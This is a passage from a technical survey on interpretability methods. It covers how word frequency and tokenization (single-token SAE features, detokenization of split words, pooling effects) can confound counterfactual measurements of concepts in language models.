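*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter definition, based on the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly. The gap between the highest and second-highest activations had to be at least 30% of the highest, one word and its variants had to make up at least 60% of the 20 tokens, and the token had to be a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 24,576 features in layer 0 (1.35%) met these criteria, compared with only 33 in the other eleven layers combined.

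Only one feature in layer 8 passed, compared with the 76% that Dooms and Wilhelm found in that layer, because this test is stricter. A feature that is about equally active for "weeks", "months" and "years" counts towards their 76% but fails this test. Most features that a single token can activate are therefore not specific to one word.

Most of the words with their own features have medium frequency. Cho and colleagues compared these features with the layer's remaining features, which they call polysemantic because each responds to more than one thing. The table's second column is calculated from the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

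| Frequency rank of the token | Share of vocabulary | Single-token features | Polysemantic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 2% | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 18% | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Above 10,000 | 80% | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that medium-frequency words are common enough to justify a feature of their own, while rare words have to share features and very common function words depend on context. Relative to band size, however, the middle band has about 2.4 single-token features per 100 tokens, the top band 1.9 and the bottom band 0.2. The clearest contrast is therefore between rare tokens and all others, although the rule against word fragments may account for part of it. An edit that replaces a medium-frequency word with a rare one is more likely to switch off a dedicated feature than to switch one on.

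### What happens when a single-token feature is removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the model's output. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active and measured the change in the model's logit for the feature's word. For comparison, they removed other features of similar activity. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison features.

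They also recorded recovery, the share of features that could be removed without the word's rank more than doubling in a readout at the same layer. High recovery suggests that other features carry the same information.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
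| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The effect was also larger in later layers. With the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing a feature in an early layer had less effect on the word's logit but disrupted the following layers more.

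The comparison between SAE families is less certain. Cho and colleagues attribute the high recovery under LlamaScope to how those SAEs were trained, but they used LlamaScope only on the two Llama-type models, so the models themselves could be the cause. The Gemma results are better evidence because they compare two SAE families on the same network. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, removing the feature for the token "al" lowered the token's logit by 0.38 under GemmaScope and by 2.72 under BatchTopK.

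The measurement is also narrow. If a feature is active at its own word, the logit there is for the same word occurring again immediately afterwards. Because the feature's direction resembles the word's embedding, subtracting it could lower that logit almost automatically. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the single-token features with other features whose directions were as close to the embedding as they could find. The single-token features still had a larger effect in eight of nine tests, although the match was often poor. The model therefore seems to use token features, so an edit that changes them can affect its output even when the change has nothing to do with the intended concept.

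### Supposed reasoning features

A feature that researchers have already linked to an abstract concept is harder to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies features that are more active in written-out reasoning than in ordinary text. These features might represent reasoning, or they might respond to words that are common in it, like "wait" and "therefore".

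For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text, as measured by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation). They then found the tokens at which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into 64-token excerpts of ordinary text. In one version, they inserted three tokens at the start, at scattered positions or in place of other words. In others, they inserted short sequences or tokens with their usual context. If a feature represented reasoning itself, these insertions should barely have changed its activation.

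In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$. Between 23% and 66% showed large effects, with $d$ of at least 0.8. In additional tests with other models and selection rules, between 43% and 96% of the features showed any effect.

Two design choices may raise these figures. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest effect among several kinds of insertion, so every feature had several chances to pass. They also compared the result with the unchanged text rather than text with other inserted words. Some of the increase could therefore come from the disruption caused by inserting any words, which placebo edits would help measure.

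They then took 248 features that the insertions had not affected and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated a feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. But a targeted search can find a few exceptions to an otherwise reliable feature, so this result doesn't show how often the features fail on ordinary text.

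### Token concentration scores

Ma and colleagues also calculated how much of each feature's activity falls on few tokens. They ranked the tokens by the feature's average activity and added up its activity on the top 30:

$$C_j = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{top 30}} n_v\, \bar{f}_{jv}}{\sum_{v} n_v\, \bar{f}_{jv}},$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs and $\bar{f}_{jv}$ is the feature's average activity there. Depending on the configuration, between 30% and 78% of the selected features had a score above 0.5, which means that 30 tokens accounted for more than half of their activity.

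The score depends on the dataset as well as the feature, because $n_v$ is a count of tokens in that dataset. In all seven combinations of model and layer, features selected on a general question-answering dataset were more often concentrated than those selected on mathematics problems. Yet in five of the seven, fewer of the question-answering features responded to inserted tokens. A high score therefore shows which tokens a feature is usually active on, but not that those tokens are enough to activate it.

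### Can a token feature still carry a concept?

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why SAEs might prefer cue words to reasoning. They describe an activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the fixed direction of a cue such as "wait" and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over many other directions, which represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. An SAE that penalizes total activity with strength $\lambda$ shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, so nearly all of them disappear, and less than 0.3% of their combined squared length remains.

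The argument works only if reasoning is spread over many directions. If a concept had one stable direction of its own, the SAE would capture it just as it captures the cue. The model therefore explains why an SAE might miss a concept spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that SAEs generally capture tokens more readily than concepts.

Ma and colleagues also accept that words are part of how reasoning is expressed, and that a feature may respond both to a cue and to the reasoning around it. Words and concepts are even more closely connected for many other concepts. A feature for revulsion should activate on "abhor", because the word expresses revulsion. Inserting "abhor" into neutral text would activate it, so token injection alone cannot distinguish a revulsion feature from a feature for the word.

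To tell whether a feature responds to a word or to a concept, a researcher has to vary the two independently. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two sentences to do this for the word "wait" and the concept of backtracking, which means revising a plan. The table adds the two remaining cases.

| | Backtracking | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | "Wait, the route is blocked; let's try another" | "Please wait by the entrance" |
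| Without "wait" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | "The entrance is on the left" |

A token feature is active in both sentences of the top row, and a concept feature is active in both sentences of the left column. A feature that is active only in the top left sentence responds to the word only when it signals backtracking. Such a feature carries information about the concept but would not activate when backtracking is worded differently.

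For "love" and "abhor", the same test would include several expressions of dislike, such as "hate" and "can't stand", and sentences that mention "abhor" without expressing dislike. It should also include an affectionate word as rare as "abhor". If the feature is active for both rare words and for none of the common ones, it probably responds to word frequency rather than revulsion.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3.5-9B. After they removed the cue words from passages with backtracking, two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5% of the cases, while an SAE trained on the average activation of longer passages detected 66%. These figures do not account for false alarms. In a blinded check of 1,000 random features per SAE, 17.2% of the features from a token-level SAE represented a higher-level concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 34.8%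 for the passage-level SAE. The other features are not necessarily token features, since some may have no clear interpretation.

Dooms and Wilhelm propose changing the SAE in a different way. They add a table with one learned vector per token, which the decoder adds to its reconstruction:

$$\hat{h} = W_d f + b + T_v.$$

The table supplies what is typical of token $v$, so the features can specialize in what the context adds. In the resulting SAEs, a single token could activate fewer than 5% of the features. The SAEs also needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality.

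With this remedy, a counterfactual comparison of the features alone can miss part of a concept's effect. The vector for a token includes whatever its occurrences have in common, which for an emotional word probably includes part of its emotional meaning. If an edit changes the concept by replacing that word, the table captures some of the concept's effect along with the effect of frequency.

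## What changes inside the model when a substitute splits into more tokens?

A single-token feature can represent a word only if the tokenizer keeps the word whole. When the tokenizer splits a substitute, the model must assemble the word from pieces across several positions and layers. Suppose again that "abhor" becomes " ab" and "hor", so that "I abhor my dog" has five tokens and "I love my dog" has four.

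### What each piece contains

Suppose a tokenizer keeps " love" whole but splits " abhor" into " ab" and "hor", and " abide" into " ab" and "ide". In a model that predicts the next token, the activation at " ab" depends only on "I" and " ab", so it is identical in "I abhor" and "I abide" at every layer. Comparing the activations at " love" and " ab" therefore compares a complete word with the beginning of several possible words.

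In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) compared activations at different pieces of a word in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical prefixes at the start and suffixes at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords based on one activation. Its accuracy was 89% at the last piece but only 61% at the second-to-last piece of longer words, compared with 50% for guessing.

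The last piece also starts out with little information about the word. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "directing" into "direct" and "ing", and the embedding of "ing" is the same in every word that ends with this token. In the first layers, the last piece of a rare verb can therefore look like a very common token. Other pieces have no meaning of their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which becomes " n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

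### How early layers merge the pieces

Detokenization is the process by which a model combines the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole. Kamoda and colleagues studied its first step in GPT-2 using only the model's weights, without running any text through it. GPT-2's input at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, and normalization divides this sum by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. An attention head in the first layer then scores position $j$ as

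$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^{\top} W (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^{\top}(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j},$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fixed weights of the head. A higher score means more attention from $i$ to $j$.

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, $e_i^{\top} W e_j$, depends only on which two tokens are involved. For the current token "iens", head 7 gives the highest score in the vocabulary to " sap", which makes " sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", which makes "Aliens". The terms that contain only position vectors give nearby tokens higher scores. Together, these terms direct attention to a token that is both close and likely to combine with the current one.

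The term $b^{\top} e_j$ depends only on the token that receives the attention, and in several heads it gives rare tokens more attention. Its correlation with the token's count in a large web corpus is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. Rare tokens' embeddings have higher variance, but dividing by $\sigma_j$ removes nearly all of that difference, so it cannot explain the effect. Since the counts are for tokens, a rare word made of common pieces would get less of this extra attention than an equally rare word with its own token.

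*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) artificially split words that Llama 2's tokenizer keeps whole, then compared the last piece's activation near the end of the network with that of the intact word. The split "po" + "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the intact "poor", but "err" + "or" had only 0.48 with "error".

The splits of "poor" and "error" both end in "or", so the difference has to come from what attention brings over from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero). Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final result 53% of the way towards the other word. They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the output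 of the feed-forward network in the same layer moved it 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

The attention effect seems much stronger within split words, though part of it might occur between any two neighbouring words. On matching measures, the same intervention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

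The model can also fail to merge the tokens. After " ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicted nearly the same next words as after the intact "advanced". After " advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word, even though this split follows the word's grammar. The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits that came closest to the intact word, and in 24% among the fifth that were furthest from it. A substitute that merges badly could make a concept's effect look weak even if the model represents the concept well.

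Successfully merging a word's pieces also changes the activations. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation. In the early layers, the probes became much worse at identifying both the earlier pieces and the last piece itself at the last piece of multi-token words, but not at other tokens. A comparison of "love" with "hor" would therefore include a difference in how well the probes can identify the current token, which is unrelated to affection or revulsion. The activation may still contain the information in a form that these probes cannot detect.

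### The layer at which the word is complete

The studies of Llama 2 give different answers about when merging ends, because they measure different things.

| Measurement at the last piece | Words | Layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the activation closes 80% of the gap to the intact word | artificially split in two | 2 | Busigin and Pinter |
| The same | artificially split in six | 6 | Busigin and Pinter |
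| The model can repeat the word from this activation alone | naturally split | best at 5 to 7 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| The closest input embedding is that of the whole word | artificially split | best at 15 | Kaplan and colleagues |

By layer 2, the activation contains most of the information the model needs to complete a two-piece word, but its resemblance to the whole word's embedding doesn't peak until around layer 15. A researcher who compares activations at layer 3 may therefore be comparing a complete word representation with one that has most of the necessary information but not yet in the same form.

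The timing also varies between models. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models and found the process took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, and five to ten in those with a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. They suspect models with learned vectors must first compute which token comes directly before, but did not test this.

Words that the tokenizer always splits are harder to study because they have no intact version for comparison. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's activation into a prompt to repeat a word. For 22.6% of naturally split words, the model failed to produce the right word whichever layer the activation came from. A model could represent a word's meaning and still fail to spell it out, so the share of words without a usable representation is probably below 22.6%.

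### What moves after the split word

In GPT-2, "my" and "dog" receive different position vectors in the five-token sentence, so their activations change before the first layer. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares and adds nothing to the residual stream, so attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. "My" and "dog" are still neighbours, and "dog" is still two positions from the end of the verb, but its distance from "I" grows from three to four.

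Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's position vector for the first position has exceptionally high variance, and they suggest that the model uses this position to absorb surplus attention. If the edited word opens the text, a one-token word occupies this position, but the last token of a split word comes later. The difference between their activations would therefore include a large position effect.

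The extra token also takes part in attention. The weights from one position always add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where the scores now include the usual scaling. If "dog" gave all positions the same score, each would get a weight of 0.25 in the four-token sentence and 0.20 in the five-token one. The verb's total weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, and each of the other words would lose a fifth of its weight.

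Real attention scores are unequal, and a piece with a very low score has little effect. In two-token words, Kaplan and colleagues found that attention from the second piece to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. They measured attention only from the second piece, so later words may still attend to the first.

### How token count changes a pooled vector

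Mean pooling adds an effect that needs no change in the model at all. Take a text with nine shared tokens, whose average activation is $S$, and one word with activation $w$. The pooled vector is

$$m = 0.90\,S + 0.10\,w.$$

Now replace the word with one that has three tokens, with an average activation of $u$. The text has twelve tokens, and the weight of the nine shared ones falls from 0.90 to 0.75:

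$$m' = 0.75\,S + 0.25\,u.$$

The difference between the two vectors is

$$m' - m = 0.10\,(u - w) + 0.15\,(u - S).$$

A one-token substitute with activation $u$ would produce only the term $0.10\,(u - w)$. The term $0.15\,(u - S)$ comes from the two extra tokens. It moves the pooled vector towards the new word and away from the rest of the text, even if the activations of the shared tokens stay the same.

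Suppose that nine shared tokens each score 1 along a concept vector and the original word, a single token, scores 3. If the substitute splits into three tokens that also score 3 each, the mean score rises from 1.2 to 1.5, even though the concept has not changed. A one-token substitute would have to score 6, twice as much as the original word, to produce the same rise.

A longer text does not solve this. With 99 shared tokens, the weight on $u - S$ falls from 0.15 to about 0.019, but the weight on $u - w$ falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 1.9 and approaches 2 as the text grows. In general, for $n$ shared tokens and a substitute of $k$ tokens, it is

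$$\frac{n(k-1)}{n+k}.$$

Outlier tokens can make the shift much larger. If one of the nine shared tokens has an activation of length 500, as some tokens in Llama 2 do, its contribution to the mean shrinks from 50 to about 42. Ordinary activations are much shorter, so this change could outweigh the effect of the edited word.

### Mean, sum, maximum and last token

The extra tokens have different effects under other ways of reducing a text to one vector. The table continues the example and gives each shared token a score of 1. In its last column, the three pieces score 0, 1 and 3, as they might if only the last piece represents the whole word.

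| Readout | One token: 3 | Three tokens: 3, 3, 3 | Three tokens: 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Sum | 12 | 18 | 13 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Last token of the text (shared) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a word splits into more pieces, the mean activation can rise or fall, depending on what the early pieces contain. With the sum, the shared tokens cancel out if their activations stay the same, so any difference comes from the edited word. But the sum counts each piece in full, so a word can gain weight just by having more pieces. The sum and the mean point in the same direction, so the cosine similarity between two texts is the same with either.

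The maximum doesn't depend on weights and is stable in this example, but every additional token is another chance for a high value. If an SAE feature fires by accident at 1% of positions, independently at each position, it has a 1% chance of firing in a one-token word and about a 3% chance of firing at least once in a three-token word. Researchers who count a feature as present if it is active anywhere in the text would find more features in the edited version.

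The last token has the same weight whatever the token count. The table shows no change for the last token only because the example holds all shared activations fixed. In a real model, the last token is at a new position and distributes its attention over more tokens. If the edited word ends the text, the readout uses the word's last piece and depends on how well the model has combined the pieces.

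### One pair under two tokenizers

Whether a pair lines up token by token depends on the model's vocabulary. The table shows "I abhor my dog" under two hypothetical tokenizers, only one of which has a token for "abhor".

| Position | Original, both tokenizers | Edited, with a token for "abhor" | Edited, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | I | I |
| 2 | love | abhor | ab |
| 3 | my | my | hor |
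| 4 | dog | dog | my |
| 5 | | | dog |

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, so pairs of prompts that line up token by token in Llama 3 may not line up in Llama 2. When a pair doesn't line up, a researcher can't compare its two versions position by position.

Changing only a word's capitalization can change how many tokens it splits into. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, so lowercasing the word would move everything after it two positions later.

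### Changing the tokens but not the text

To separate token count from meaning and word frequency, researchers can split the same text into different tokens. Tokenizers always produce one segmentation, but researchers could also give the model "cats" as "ca" and "ts".

In English, models often keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens in a non-standard way. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with randomly chosen segmentations. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its original performance on average, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. Finer segmentations generally reduced performance more.

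Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did much worse and often produced garbled text. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model process unusually segmented text as if it were misspelled, but only base models imitate the supposed errors. If so, activations might also contain information about misspelling, which a researcher could mistake for part of an edit's effect.

Similar answers do not require similar activations. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured the activations directly in OLMo-2-7B. For programming prompts, they recorded the activation at the final token under the normal segmentation, $h^0$, and under many alternatives, $h^{\mu}$, and calculated the displacement

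$$x^{\mu} = h^{\mu} - h^{0}.$$

Resegmentation moved the activations partly in a consistent direction, because the displacements did not largely cancel out in the average, as they would have if the alternatives had added only random noise. Both the average displacement and its variance shrank considerably during training but did not disappear. The exception was the final layer, where the average grew. Only a normalization step separates this layer from the one before, so the growth may reflect rescaling rather than greater sensitivity to segmentation. The experiment resegmented much of each prompt, so splitting a single word would probably have a smaller effect.

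Longer sequences account for only part of the effect of splitting a word into more tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. Random segmentation reduced performance by an average of 24% in Llama 3.1, 11% in Qwen3 and 10% in Gemma 3. On one task, most of the loss remained when they used only segmentations within 5% of the normal length. Two texts with the same token count can therefore differ because of where the token boundaries fall.

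Ghosh and Jyothi also used the last token's final activation to find a sentence's translation among many candidates. When they resegmented the sentences, accuracy fell in all three models. Using the last token avoids the weighting problem of the mean, but it is still sensitive to segmentation.

Much of this sensitivity comes from training on a single segmentation. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* by Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), random segmentation reduced the accuracy of a normally trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. After fine-tuning on varied segmentations, the model's accuracy stayed almost constant under random segmentation. The paper's main tasks concern the letters within words, which probably makes segmentation matter more than usual.

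Experiments that split words artificially may overstate the effect of a natural split in a counterfactual pair. In a model's training data, "cats" rarely or never appears as "ca" and "ts", whereas "abhor" is split into the same pieces every time it occurs in that form.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) avoids artificial splits by comparing tokens just inside and just outside a tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff. Tokenizers add tokens in order until the vocabulary is full, so tokens close to the cutoff on either side should be similar. Models with 850 million parameters gave a string of characters about 2.7 times as much probability when it had its own token. Splitting a word therefore raised its surprisal by about 1.4 bits, so a split substitute can have higher surprisal than the original word even when it has the same word frequency and an equally plausible meaning.

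## How does a difference in frequency or token count pass for a concept effect?

A researcher who edits a text measures only the total difference in activations, which combines the effect of the concept with the effects of word frequency and token count. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes several things at once.

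Random extra changes would mostly cancel out in an average over many pairs. But if most substitutes are rarer than the originals or have more tokens, the extra changes shift the average in one direction.

### The difference as a sum

Let $D_i$ be the measured difference for pair $i$: the value for the text with the concept minus the value for the text without it. The value could be a probe score or the activation's position along a concept vector. The simplest model of the difference is

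$$D_i = \tau + \beta\,\Delta F_i + \gamma\,\Delta K_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\tau$ is the concept effect, and $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta K_i$ are the differences in log frequency and token count. With logarithms to base 10, $\Delta F_i = -1$ means the word in the text with the concept is ten times rarer. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the changes in the measurement per unit of $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta K_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with a mean of zero.

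The average over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar{D} = \tau + \beta\,\overline{\Delta F} + \gamma\,\overline{\Delta K} + \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

If the noise is independent between pairs and has standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over $n$ pairs has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Adding pairs therefore shrinks the average noise but not the frequency and token-count terms, which depend on the mean differences in frequency and token count.

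Statisticians call this error omitted variable bias. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) applies the idea to the effects of texts on their readers. It separates the attribute under study from the rest of the text and derives an upper limit for the bias. Two factors in this limit are how much the omitted properties would help to predict the readers' responses and how much they would help to tell texts with the attribute from texts without it. The terms above have the same structure, because frequency causes bias only if it affects the measurement ($\beta \neq 0$) and differs between the two sides on average ($\overline{\Delta F} \neq 0$).

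### A measured effect without a concept effect

Suppose a researcher replaces plain verbs with formal ones to test whether a model represents formality. The numbers in this example are invented. The probe score does not depend on formality, so $\tau = 0$. It rises by 0.2 when a word is ten times rarer ($\beta = -0.2$) and by 0.1 for each extra token ($\gamma = 0.1$).

| Pair | $\Delta F$ | $\Delta K$ | Frequency term | Token-count term | Noise | Measured difference |
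|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mean | −1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The score is higher for the formal version in every pair, by 0.40 on average. If the measured differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval for 100 similar pairs runs from about 0.32 to 0.48. For 10,000 pairs, it narrows to between 0.392 and 0.408, but the average difference it estimates is still not the effect of formality.

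### A concept effect that disappears

The same two terms can also hide a real effect. Suppose the probe is for affection and the researcher compares texts containing verbs like "love" with texts containing verbs like "abhor". The coefficients are the same as before, but now the concept effect is 0.40. The affectionate verbs are more common ($\overline{\Delta F} = 1.5$) and have one token fewer ($\overline{\Delta K} = -1$), so the average is

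$$\bar{D} = 0.40 - 0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.$$

The researcher would conclude that the score does not respond to affection.

The biases from frequency and token count can also cancel, so removing only one of them can make an estimate worse. If $\gamma$ were −0.3 in the formality example, the two terms would be 0.30 and −0.30, and the average would be zero, which happens to be correct. A researcher who then matched the words for frequency but not token count would get −0.30.

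### What the linear model leaves out

In the model, every tenfold drop in frequency has the same effect. This doesn't hold for the output embeddings of OLMo-1B, whose length first rises with frequency and then falls.

If $\beta$ differs between pairs, the average frequency term becomes

$$\overline{\beta_i\,\Delta F_i} = \bar{\beta}\,\overline{\Delta F} + \mathrm{Cov}(\beta_i, \Delta F_i).$$

If one pair has $\Delta F = 1$ and $\beta = -0.1$ and another has $\Delta F = -1$ and $\beta = -0.5$, their mean frequency difference is zero, but their average frequency term is 0.2. Equal average frequencies on both sides therefore guarantee an unbiased result only if frequency has about the same effect in every pair.

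The concept effect may also depend on frequency. A model that has seen "abhor" less often than "hate" might represent the revulsion in it less clearly. There is then no single $\tau$, and the average describes the words in the dataset but may not hold for others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how a property of a text affects the score it gets from a reward model, which rates the quality of answers. It explicitly assumes that there are no such interactions. Its proof requires the score to be the sum of one part that depends on the property and another that depends on whatever else a rewrite changes.

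A regression of $D_i$ on $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta K_i$ could in principle estimate all three effects. However, tokenizers tend to split rare words, so the two differences often change together, which makes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ hard to separate. The estimate of $\tau$ is the predicted difference for a pair with equal frequency and token count. If the dataset contains no pairs that are nearly equal in both, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the effects are linear.

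### How each comparison goes wrong

The same model applies to whole activations if its terms are vectors:

$$h'_i - h_i = c + \Delta F_i\,u_F + \Delta K_i\,u_K + e_i.$$

Here $h'_i$ belongs to the text with the concept, $c$ is the concept's contribution, and $u_F$ and $u_K$ are the contributions of one unit of log frequency and one extra token.

If the concept and frequency contributions to the difference between two activations are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared distance. A concept contribution of length 3 and a frequency contribution of length 4 give a distance of 5. Without any concept contribution, the distance would still be 4. Noise also makes distances longer on average, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel across pairs.

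The share of answers that an edit changes also doesn't show the direction of those changes. Yang and colleagues found that a model changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to a statistically indistinguishable 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. Gender could still have an effect, because swapping it could shift answers consistently in one direction while paraphrasing shifts them in random directions. When Yang and colleagues tested the direction of the change in another task, classifying occupations from biographies, they found a small but clear gender bias.

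**Concept vector.** Averaging the differences removes the noise and leaves

$$c + \overline{\Delta F}\,u_F + \overline{\Delta K}\,u_K.$$

If the concept contributes a length of 3 and frequency contributes a perpendicular length of 4, this vector points 53 degrees away from the concept's true direction. Text with rarer words then tends to score higher on the supposed concept. The vector can also tilt without a frequency difference in the data if the model's directions for the concept and the nuisance are similar. In restaurant reviews, Klein found this for opinions on food and service, whose directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83.

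A probe can classify its training texts accurately by detecting any property that separates the classes. If 90% of the formal texts contain a rare verb and 90% of the plain texts do not, a probe that detects only rarity is 90% accurate. The problem is even harder to notice when a probe detects both the concept and rarity. Let $T$ be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and let $N$ be 1 for texts with a rare word and 0 for the others. As Klein points out for nuisances in general, the scores $T$ and $T + 0.5N$ both rank every text with the concept above every text without it. Both therefore classify the texts perfectly, but the second also rises by 0.5 when an edit introduces a text's first rare word without changing the concept.

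**Sparse-autoencoder features.** A researcher who looks for a formality feature usually ranks thousands of features by how much their activity differs between the two sides. Ignoring noise and thresholds, the difference for feature $j$ is

$$\bar{D}_j = \tau_j + \beta_j\,\overline{\Delta F} + \gamma_j\,\overline{\Delta K}.$$

Features with a large $\beta_j$ and no response to formality can therefore appear at the top of the ranking. The texts that activate such a feature most might contain "commence", "endeavour" and "remuneration", so a researcher who labels the feature from these texts would find "formal language" a good fit. Rare slang would activate the feature too, but a dataset of plain and formal verbs has none. The supposed reasoning features that responded to inserted words such as "wait" are a similar case, except that they responded to particular tokens rather than to frequency.

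### Why common checks don't reveal the bias

Researchers often test a probe on held-out pairs. If the same editor wrote these pairs with the same instructions as the training pairs, both sets have about the same frequency difference, so a probe that relies on frequency passes the test. The test can reveal this problem only if concept and frequency are related differently in the test pairs than in the training pairs.

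Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, made such a comparison for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual datasets, a sentence that follows from another tends to have the more frequent verb. They split a test set into cases that fit this pattern and cases that reverse it, then tested four models before and after fine-tuning on a dataset where the pattern is very strong. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect ranking.

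| Model | Fits pattern, before | Fits pattern, after | Reverses pattern, before | Reverses pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

In the three smaller models, fine-tuning produced large gains on cases that fit the pattern and almost none on the others. A test set with the usual pattern would have made the models look much better at inference than they were. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models use frequency as a shortcut. The models could also have learned to accept whichever sentence is more general, because general verbs tend to be more frequent. The results concern the models' answers, but a probe trained on similarly skewed data could learn the same shortcut.

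Another common check is steering, in which the researcher adds the concept vector to the model's activations as it generates text and sees whether the text changes as expected. A tilted vector can pass this check because it still has a component along the true direction $c$. In that case, the model does represent the concept, but the researcher overestimates how much of the measured difference comes from it.

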